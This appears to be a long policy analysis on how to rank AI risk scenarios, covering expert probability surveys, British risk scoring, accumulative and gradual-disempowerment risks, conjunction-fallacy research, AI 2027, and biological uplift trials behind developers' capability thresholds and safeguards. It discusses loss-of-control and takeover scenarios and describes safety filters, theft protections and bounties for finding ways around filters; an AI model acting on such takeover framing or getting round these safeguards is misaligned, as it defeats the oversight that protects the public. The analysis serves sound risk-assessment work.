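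Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after pilot testing because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. Even the higher threshold seems to let slow harms qualify, since a harm costing $20 billion a year would reach it over the five years. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year. If the survey had counted only deaths, the ranking might have been very different. Readers can't work out that ranking from the answers, because each expert gave one set of percentages per risk, covering every kind of harm.

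The probabilities may be unreliable. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and specialists often give higher chances of extreme outcomes. In forecasting tournaments, people put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although one tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Each risk also had a different group of raters, ranging from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. If some groups exaggerate the importance of their own subject more than others do, the ranking will be wrong as well as the probabilities.

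### A ranking with invented numbers

To see how much the probabilities matter, suppose a planner ranks four scenarios by expected deaths per year, which is the number of deaths a scenario would cause multiplied by the scenario's probability of occurring in a given year. All the figures are invented.

| Scenario | Deaths | Yearly chance, low to high | Expected deaths a year, low | Expected deaths a year, high |
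|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Cyberattack | 500 | 1 in 50 to 1 in 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Loss of control | 1 billion | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Accumulating harm | 2,000 every year | Certain | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Accumulating harm ranks first with the low estimates, followed by loss of control, the pandemic and the cyberattack. With the high estimates, loss of control ranks first, the pandemic second and accumulating harm third. The cyberattack is last both times, although it is the sudden disaster the planner is most likely to see.

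Most of the uncertainty in the ranking comes from loss of control, where the high estimate is 10,000 times the low one. Loss of control ranks above accumulating harm if its yearly chance exceeds 1 in 500,000, and no test or historical record could show whether the true chance is slightly above or below that. The pandemic ranks above accumulating harm if its yearly chance exceeds 1 in 5,000, which is also well within the planner's range of uncertainty.

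If the planner applies the old British minimum of 1 in 100,000, all four scenarios stay on the list with the high estimates. With the low estimates, the pandemic only just qualifies and loss of control drops out, even though it ranked second on those estimates, with ten times as many expected deaths as the pandemic. The minimum is the same however many people would die, so it works badly when one scenario would kill a hundred times as many people as the next.

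There is still a good case for requiring a minimum probability. Without one, an advocate could push a scenario up the list just by adding victims, and nobody could disprove its tiny probability. A planner could set a lower minimum for larger disasters, but would then depend even more on guesses about very rare events. Some planners avoid probabilities altogether and look for measures that would help in many scenarios.

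Under British scoring, the pandemic and loss of control would both get a 5 for deaths, and the cyberattack would get a 4. For likelihood, the cyberattack would score 3 or 4 and loss of control anywhere from 1 to 3. The pandemic, as a deliberate attack, would score 1 even at the high estimate, because its chance over two years would be just under 0.2%. A minister who looked only at the two scores might well put the cyberattack first, although it came last in both of the other rankings.

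### Harms without a date

Accumulating harm is missing from that last comparison because its score depends on the length of time over which it is counted. On the British scale, two thousand deaths a year would score 5 if counted by the year, 3 if counted by the month (about 167 deaths) and 1 if counted by the day (five or six deaths). The likelihood score doesn't correct for this, since a harm that happens every day is certain to happen within the period, however many people it kills.

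Officials used to describe a chronic risk as an increase over a set period, which gave the scenario a beginning and an end, according to the note from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. But if deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 2,500, officials might score only the extra 500 and ignore the 2,000 that people had come to accept.

Keeping risks such as disinformation and skills shortages on a separate list makes sense for organising an emergency response, because they require changes in policy rather than the boats and shelters needed in a flood. But nobody can then compare risks across the two lists to judge where money would do more good.

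Slow harms could also end in catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. She describes how manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations could make one another worse.

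If years of fake videos had taught people to ignore official warnings, and constant cyberattacks had exhausted the engineers who run the power grid, a blackout that would once have lasted a day might last weeks and lead to riots. Officials who scored each risk separately would underestimate the damage from the blackout and probably consider the fake videos a nuisance. The older British method scored single events but not several risks happening at once. The newer requirement to consider chronic risks should help, but only if officials notice how those risks combine.

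The argument depends on harm building up faster than people can repair it. Banks improve their fraud checks, engineers replace insecure software, and people may learn to distrust a video without giving up on the news. Anyone who counts the harms but not these repairs will predict too many collapses.

Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe a catastrophe that unfolds slowly, without a final shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. A company that needs workers has to pay them, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over more of this work, people lose their bargaining power, even if each replacement makes sense to the company or ministry making it. A company that kept its workers might lose business to one that replaced them, so it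 could be hard for anyone to stop.

The main dispute is whether people have influence because they are useful or because laws and institutions protect them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and many governments treat them well. This is some evidence for the second view. But those governments still depend on younger workers, and some countries that rely on oil revenue have given their citizens little say.

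Saeri and colleagues use the argument to help explain why power centralization stayed above 10% even with safeguards. They add that safeguards built into a model can't solve the problem, which they think belongs to competition policy, labour protections and other parts of government. Their category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so its high score only weakly supports Kulveit's more extreme prediction. Still, when the experts used a scale that allowed for slow and intangible harms, they ranked power centralization close to weapons, yet it barely appears in the AI companies' frameworks.

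### Asking insurers for the price

Planners could at least get better estimates of harm. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the American government ask insurers to price imagined AI disasters, as it already does for terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers had few past terrorism losses from which to estimate future ones. A 2002 law committed the federal government to paying most of the losses above a certain level. The Treasury has collected data from insurers every year since 2016, and all but the smallest have had to take part since 2017.

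For this exercise, Treasury officials describe an attack in detail. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over data centres in Virginia, while malware hits a large cloud provider. The officials give insurers the exact location of the crash and an assumed recovery time for the cloud service. Each insurer then estimates its total losses and how much of them it and the government would each pay. In another modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

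Carpenter and colleagues think that much of this expertise would carry over to AI. A hospital that loses its computers faces similar costs whether a person or an AI system planned the attack. Existing AI war games don't usually end with a calculation of the losses, which insurers have the staff and data to provide. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, so a trial version for AI would be cheap.

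However, the insurers would help rank scenarios only by harm, because they estimate what a given attack would cost and not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the discipline of underwriting would reduce the emphasis on the least plausible catastrophes. This seems doubtful, because an insurer can price an absurd scenario as carefully as a realistic one. In the invented example above, only the probabilities were uncertain, so better harm estimates would not have settled the ranking.

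Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster might be global and might trigger other disasters, which would make it much harder to price than a bomb in one city. They reply that terrorism also looked uninsurable in 2001. That is a fair reply for a cyberattack or a limited outbreak of disease, but it is less convincing for a loss of control that kills a billion people, since few insurers would be left to pay the claims. Insurers also have little reason to count harms that nobody has insured, such as the loss of political influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

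The cost of accumulating harms may be easier to estimate from records than from scenarios. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants the government to build a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation safety. Its paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't set prices without data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. Such a database would also help planners estimate the yearly cost of fraud or faulty medical advice, but they would learn much less from it about a disaster that has never happened.

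## How the detail of a scenario changes what people believe

British officials score the likelihood of a worst-case scenario as written, so each detail they add should lower the score or leave it unchanged. Readers, however, often find a scenario more likely as it gains detail. A warning that a cyberattack could close a region's hospitals for a week may sound vague, but adding a criminal group, a rented AI model and a failed backup makes it sound like something that could happen next month.

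### The arithmetic of a story

The chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance that the first happens (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). Criminals using AI to close the hospitals is therefore less likely than the hospitals closing for any reason, because a hostile state or a botched software update could also close them.

The probability of a story falls quickly as steps are added. Suppose the hospital story has five steps, and each has a 0.7 chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so it probably won't come true even though each step is likely. With a 0.9 chance at each step, it is about 0.59. These estimates have to take the earlier steps into account. Hospitals with careless software updates probably have careless backups too, and someone who estimates each step in isolation will miss that connection.

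None of this makes the harm unlikely, since there may be many routes to it. If four independent routes each have a chance of 0.168 (the unrounded figure for the first story), the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − 0.168)⁴, or about 0.52. If all four share a first step, such as AI becoming good enough at finding flaws, the chance falls to about 0.47, and it could never exceed the 0.7 chance of that first step, however many routes there were. People who dismiss an AI catastrophe as a long chain of guesses may be considering only one route. Counting many routes may also lead people to think a catastrophe is nearly certain if they forget how much those routes share.

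### Why detail convinces

The best-known experiments come from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In their 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, they described a woman called Linda, a philosophy graduate who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. They thought people were judging how well each description fitted Linda and giving that as a probability.

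Adding a plausible cause to a story about the future can make people judge it more likely. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The gap was smaller for a question about oil, with means of 0.22% for a 30% fall in American consumption and 0.36% for the same fall along with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people asked only about the fall thought of a price rise anyway.

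The forecasters' estimates depended on whether the question mentioned Poland. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, and the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first had overlooked. If so, the first group's estimate was much too low. Specialist knowledge didn't help much in a more direct test. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms, and on average 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a common one above the unusual symptom alone.

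Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without new evidence. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In results he published in 1978, each group gave the candidate it had imagined winning a better chance than the other group did.

Splitting a risk into parts also raises estimates. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people put the chance of an American dying from natural causes at 58% on average. Other people judged the causes separately, giving 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. A government would probably get a lower figure by asking about "AI catastrophe" as a single entry than by asking separately about pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control and adding up the answers.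 But Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing unusual examples could lower the estimate for the whole category, so a list of far-fetched AI disasters might make the danger seem smaller.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that such errors can disappear when researchers ask about frequencies, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. When they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many men out of 100, and 11% when they also had to estimate first how many of the men were over 55. But in 2001 Kahneman and Gigerenzer's colleague Ralph Hertwig ran joint tests, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and still found the error with some frequency wordings.

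Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible. They warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities, because people then favour an outcome that follows from one series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A vivid AI scenario could therefore lead a reader to overestimate the probability of that story and underestimate the probability of the harm as a whole.

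### Do catastrophe stories displace present harms?

Critics such as Kayser-Bril say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this on the public between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

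The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms mostly did not fall, and in the first study people became slightly more likely to think AI could cause such harms. Every group in the third study rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

The paper's title overstates its results. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, that result fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.051). The third study, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi more fairly describe the effects on present harms as mixed and say they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

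This result should not be extended to official budgets. A person can worry more about two things at once, but money a ministry spends on one is not available for the other, and legislatures can deal seriously with only a few issues at a time. The participants also read a handful of headlines once and answered straight away, while a minister may hear the same scenario for years from advisers, companies and allies. The distraction argument could therefore be wrong about the public and right about governments, or the other way round.

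### Moving support for policy

Framing can affect public support for AI regulation, at least on some subjects. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans. People who read that AI was good for the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. This shows that a short message can change policy preferences, but the result may not apply to messages about extinction.

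*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between packages of AI rules. Those who saw AI as more of a risk had a stronger preference for packages aimed at safety over innovation. Their sense of risk made less difference to whether they wanted governments or companies to regulate AI, or whether they wanted national or international rules. So a frightening scenario might win support for safety in general but do little for a particular treaty or agency. However, the study compared people who already held different views, and cautious people may simply dislike both AI and loose rules.

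Campaigners have tested which dangers get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest themes. They also note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. They recommend focusing on everyday harms to build public demand for regulation.

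Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that messages about AI should still mention catastrophe, but only at the end. In July and August 2026 the firm ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women gave running reactions to messages. The most successful message began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face incident, and then raised future catastrophes. The groups were small, and a message can test well without being accurate. A government that used such tests to choose its headline scenario would be choosing the danger that is easiest to persuade people about.

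Longer exposure may have more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and the people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from being among people who took them seriously. The audience was also atypical, since its median estimate was already 50% before the event.

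Experts' views seem harder to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and gave each of them one of four texts at random. One was a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Field found no significant difference in how the texts changed people's views, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the study could have detected only a large difference. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests that a vivid style can also put experts off.

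The best experiment on officials measured their attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*) worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators. Some received a story, such as one about rivalry with China or Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Others received neutral expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The stories raised engagement by 30% over the control, about as much as the expert information did. Economic and social stories worked equally well.

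Schiff and Schiff counted clicks, registrations and attendance at a webinar, so their results don't show whether anyone changed a vote. They sent their stories a year before ChatGPT appeared, and none described a catastrophe. Still, legislators responded about equally to very different stories, which gives reason to doubt that a catastrophe is the only way to get their attention. There seems to be no comparable experiment on whether catastrophe scenarios change officials' policies or spending.

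### *AI 2027* and its single path

*AI 2027* is detailed by design. Eli Lifland, one of its co-authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team knew of no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. According to the AI Futures Project, the team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and repeated the process. More than 100 people gave feedback. The team wrote the "race" ending first, then added the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

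Writing out a detailed scenario is a good way to find contradictions in a policy. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes AI Futures Project's work on a later scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. While writing it, the group realised that the two countries would need ways to check on each other, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. The group added a crash programme to develop the technology, which also changed its real policy priorities. A short statement in favour of a pause would probably not have exposed the problem.

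The group acknowledges that a story has to follow one path, and that writing that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability" would be awkward. Readers therefore can't tell which details the writers are sure of, and may argue about minor ones. The writers can also fool themselves, because a future they have described in painstaking detail becomes easier to imagine than those they haven't written. The group calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk, and recommends policies that would also work in other plausible futures.

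Its own example shows how this could distort an agenda. In *AI 2027*, making companies liable for harm achieves little, because OpenBrain is racing a Chinese rival and may lose control of its AI before any court could act. The group accepts that liability could matter more if the main danger were criminals misusing AI. A legislator who had read only *AI 2027* might drop a liability law that would be useful against such misuse.

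Critics disagreed about what kind of text *AI 2027* was. Inference Magazine's review said that people could read it as a step-by-step forecast or as speculative fiction meant to convert them to its authors' outlook, and recommended both. Another sceptic, Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than a forecast its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published in 2021. Under the terms that the AI Futures Project published, Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right. The bet makes financial sense for him only if he thinks his chance of losing is below 1 in 9. *AI 2027*'s authors could take it without expecting to win, because it makes financial sense for them if they think their chance of winning is above 1 in 9.

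Vance seems to be the only senior official to have said publicly that he read *AI 2027*. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, he said he had "read the paper". When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would not pause. His answer fits the critic's complaint that readers took the scenario as a warning about China. But Vance had given his Paris speech two months before *AI 2027* came out, so he may have found in it what he already believed. By July 2026 Axios was describing the Trump administration as having just come around to AI safety. That was more than a year and several generations of models later, and nothing connects the change to the scenario in particular.

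### Putting the odds beside the story

A writer can keep the persuasive detail of a scenario and still show readers how much of it is guesswork. Here is the hospital story with invented probabilities for the next five years. The reasons in the last column are the kind a real planner might give.

| Step | Chance if the earlier steps happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to search hospital software for flaws | 0.9 | Criminals already use such tools |
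| They find a serious flaw | 0.8 | AI agents have found flaws in competitions |
| They break in before anyone fixes it | 0.5 | Judgement, from past attacks |
| The ransomware spreads across the region | 0.4 | Judgement, from past attacks |
| The backups fail for a week | 0.3 | Guess |

The whole story has about a 4% chance of happening. The writer should print that figure beside the story, along with the chance that the region's hospitals close for a week for any reason, which might be 10%. Without the second figure, readers could mistake 4% for the chance of a closure from any cause. Given the experiments on frequencies, "about 4 in 100" may work better than a percentage.

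Readers can use the last column to see which numbers to doubt. The first two steps rest on evidence about AI, but the weakest number is the chance that the backups fail. If that could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, the chance of the whole story ranges from about 1% to 9%. The hospitals could narrow that range by testing their backups, without waiting for new research on AI.

The writer should also include at least one contrasting story. The two endings of *AI 2027* are only a partial contrast, because both begin with the same rapid automation of AI research. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, instead built a set of AI scenarios with advice from an independent group of experts and from existing scenario projects. For the hospitals, a useful second story would be one with no attacker, in which a supplier's faulty update takes down the booking system across the region. Restricting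 AI models would help only in the attack story, but working backups would help in both.

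## Turning a scenario into tests and capability thresholds

A company or regulator that wants to act on a scenario needs a test for at least one of its steps, and a result that obliges somebody to respond. A probability for each step is not enough. The engineered pandemic is the best example because developers have already used it to build working safeguards, and outside researchers have since run trials that partly check the developers' reasoning.

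### From an attacker to a safeguard

Turning a scenario into a test starts with choosing who might carry it out. Anthropic chose people with a basic background in science or engineering who might try to develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains why the company worries about biology in particular. A virus can spread far beyond its first victims, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered some of the practical barriers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that experts in neighbouring fields may also misuse AI, using it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Because they would need different help from a novice, assessing that risk would require a different test.

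The next task is to find the step that limits this actor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 0.8 chance of writing a workable plan, a 0.5 chance of getting the materials and a 0.02 chance of completing the laboratory work, so the whole attempt has a 0.008 chance of success. Perfect advice on one step can raise that step's chance to at most 1, which would multiply the chance of the whole attempt by 1.25 for planning, 2 for materials and 50 for laboratory work. A model could therefore score perfectly on a test of planning and still make this attacker only slightly more likely to succeed.

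Biosecurity researchers disagree about which step is hardest. Many point to tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn in the lab and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest kind of misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience is poor protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak write for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also designs tests for AI models.

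The planner then has to decide how much uplift would matter. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift" because they have no number attached, so nobody can enforce them consistently. A sensible threshold depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack. If ten people try in a decade, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected number of successes is 0.01. An AI model that doubles each person's chance raises it to 0.02. If the model also encourages 100 people to try instead of ten, it rises to 0.2. A trial can measure the doubling but not the tenfold increase in attempts, because its participants have already agreed to make the attempt.

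Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so every test uses a substitute task. They can put written questions to a model, ask people to write plans with and without its help, or have people do laboratory work with harmless materials. Laboratory trials do not always cost more than other tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the cost of the largest laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for a leading virology question test and $2.9 million for another biology test. But the trial took four people more than a year, whereas a developer can put the same questions to each new model.

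Finally, the planner sets a threshold and attaches a safeguard to it. The threshold needs a number and a rule for uncertain results. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to apply stricter protections if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The safeguard should interrupt the step that worries the planner. A filter on biology conversations can stop a chatbot from coaching a novice, but it does nothing if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. Anthropic therefore combines its filters with protection against theft.

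### How the biological evidence developed

Early in 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each published a trial testing whether language models helped people with the research and planning behind a biological attack. Neither found a statistically significant advantage over using the internet alone. The models in those trials are now several generations old.

By mid-2025 Anthropic was getting a different result from trials that gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. All had basic internet resources, and some also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic accepts that such trials are imperfect, because a real attacker would also need materials, practical skill and persistence.

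Models were also overtaking specialists on written questions. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on test questions from their own specialities. Because the comparison involved no novices, it was good evidence that a model had knowledge an attacker might want, but not that the attacker could use it.

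In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The model's test results had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic training develop weapons, though it had not determined that the model needed the stricter protections. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had decided to prepare the protections even though its previous model did not require them.

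The main new safeguard was a set of filters that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around the filters. To prevent theft, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how quickly data could leave its systems. Because a model's files are very large, these limits would make copying them slow and give the company a better chance of noticing.

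Acting early has a drawback, since filters sometimes block legitimate scientists. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded the model was below the threshold. But METR points out that filters of this kind probably took months to develop. A company that waited for a trial to reveal a danger would have no filters ready to use.

Two trials published in February 2026 compared novices with access to AI models to novices with only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), participants attempted problems on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), participants worked in a real laboratory, using harmless materials to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

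| | Computer trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Internet only | About 5% accuracy | 5 of 76 people (6.6%) completed the three core tasks |
| With AI models | Over 17% accuracy | 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them |

Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues were roughly three and a half times as accurate with AI as without it. That is a large effect, though smaller than the 4.16 times the paper reports, which is an odds ratio. On the virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts averaged 22% with 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. However, all the written questions went to a group of just ten people, and the other 47 did coding tasks, usually one each.

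The laboratory trial was much larger than earlier ones, which had ten participants or fewer. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight and found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well at some fairly basic tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another pilot, which Los Alamos National Laboratory ran with employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory.

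The larger trial had 153 participants, but its results were largely inconclusive because only nine completed the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Some results suggested that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate stages.

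Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report, but it is still useful to a planner. The imaginary AI Risk Office set its threshold at a doubling, which lies inside that range, so the Office could not have used this trial to declare the models either safe or dangerous.

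### Why a question test and a laboratory trial disagree

Test questions written by experts already include the technical terms and relevant facts, whereas a novice at a lab bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Even in the computer trial, novices often failed to get the models' best answers. On a molecular biology test, novices with access to models scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%.

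In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

Question tests also leave out parts of the scenario on purpose. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the virology test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The report gives results only for text questions, omitting 172 of the test's 279 questions because they require images, although someone in a laboratory has to interpret what they see.

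*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks and traces some of the novices' failures to poor choices of DNA and method, not just a lack of practical skill. One task began with choosing which pieces of DNA to join, and a good model should be able to make that choice from the information provided. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, so the work at the bench looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, including wrong ones, and only 29 people used a combination and a method in their final attempts that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%.

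This changes what the trial implies for the scenario, because a better model can correct bad advice but can't improve a novice's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back. But they did not test novices in the laboratory with those models, and 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed. SecureBio, which did the reanalysis with RAND, also designed the virology test, so it has some interest in showing that high scores on such tests matter.

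The size of the uplift also depends on what the comparison group has. For one difficult virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the key scientific paper. Novices without AI then scored 58% and those with it scored 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI may have helped on other problems partly by finding the right source. If so, the uplift would be smaller for an attacker who already knew what to read.

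Planners learn more from a low score on a question test than from a high one. If a model can't answer the questions, it probably can't coach a novice through the work. Until recently, companies used low scores to help rule out the danger, but they can't do that now that models outscore experts. A laboratory trial is closer to the scenario, but its result applies to particular people, tasks and models. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so their trial provides no evidence about whether an attacker could obtain either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* notes that interpreting such a result for biosecurity requires judgements about many things outside the trial.

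Trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the laboratory work, and a trial that takes a year to organise could miss a sudden change like the 2026 jump in models' hacking ability. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker question tests. This would work for a model the developer can restrict after release, but not for one whose files anyone can download.

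Automation could make novices' practical skill less important. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step biology and software tasks, leading models matched or exceeded human experts. One model also wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a newer test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to complete as much as it could of a simulated laboratory workflow, using harmless organisms. If an attacker could hand most of the bench work to machines, a trial of novices' manual skills would no longer test the limiting step, and planners would need to know who has access to the robots.

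### A threshold without an attacker

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research concerns the danger of rapid progress by the company and its models, with no outside attacker involved. Uplift here means how much faster research goes with AI than without it. This is very hard to test because there is no equivalent Anthropic working without AI for comparison.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. But it compared two periods without randomisation, and a company's staff, budget and computing power also change over time, so the share due to AI remains a judgement. Well-specified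 tasks are also the easiest to score, and progress might depend more on deciding which research is worth doing.

Five days later, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because the threshold covers an expected speed-up as well as an observed one.

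A good argument for including expectations is that, if research is speeding up, a company that waits for conclusive measurements may have little time left to prepare. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it protected Claude Opus 4 before determining that the model needed it. No test had shown in either case that current models were over the threshold.

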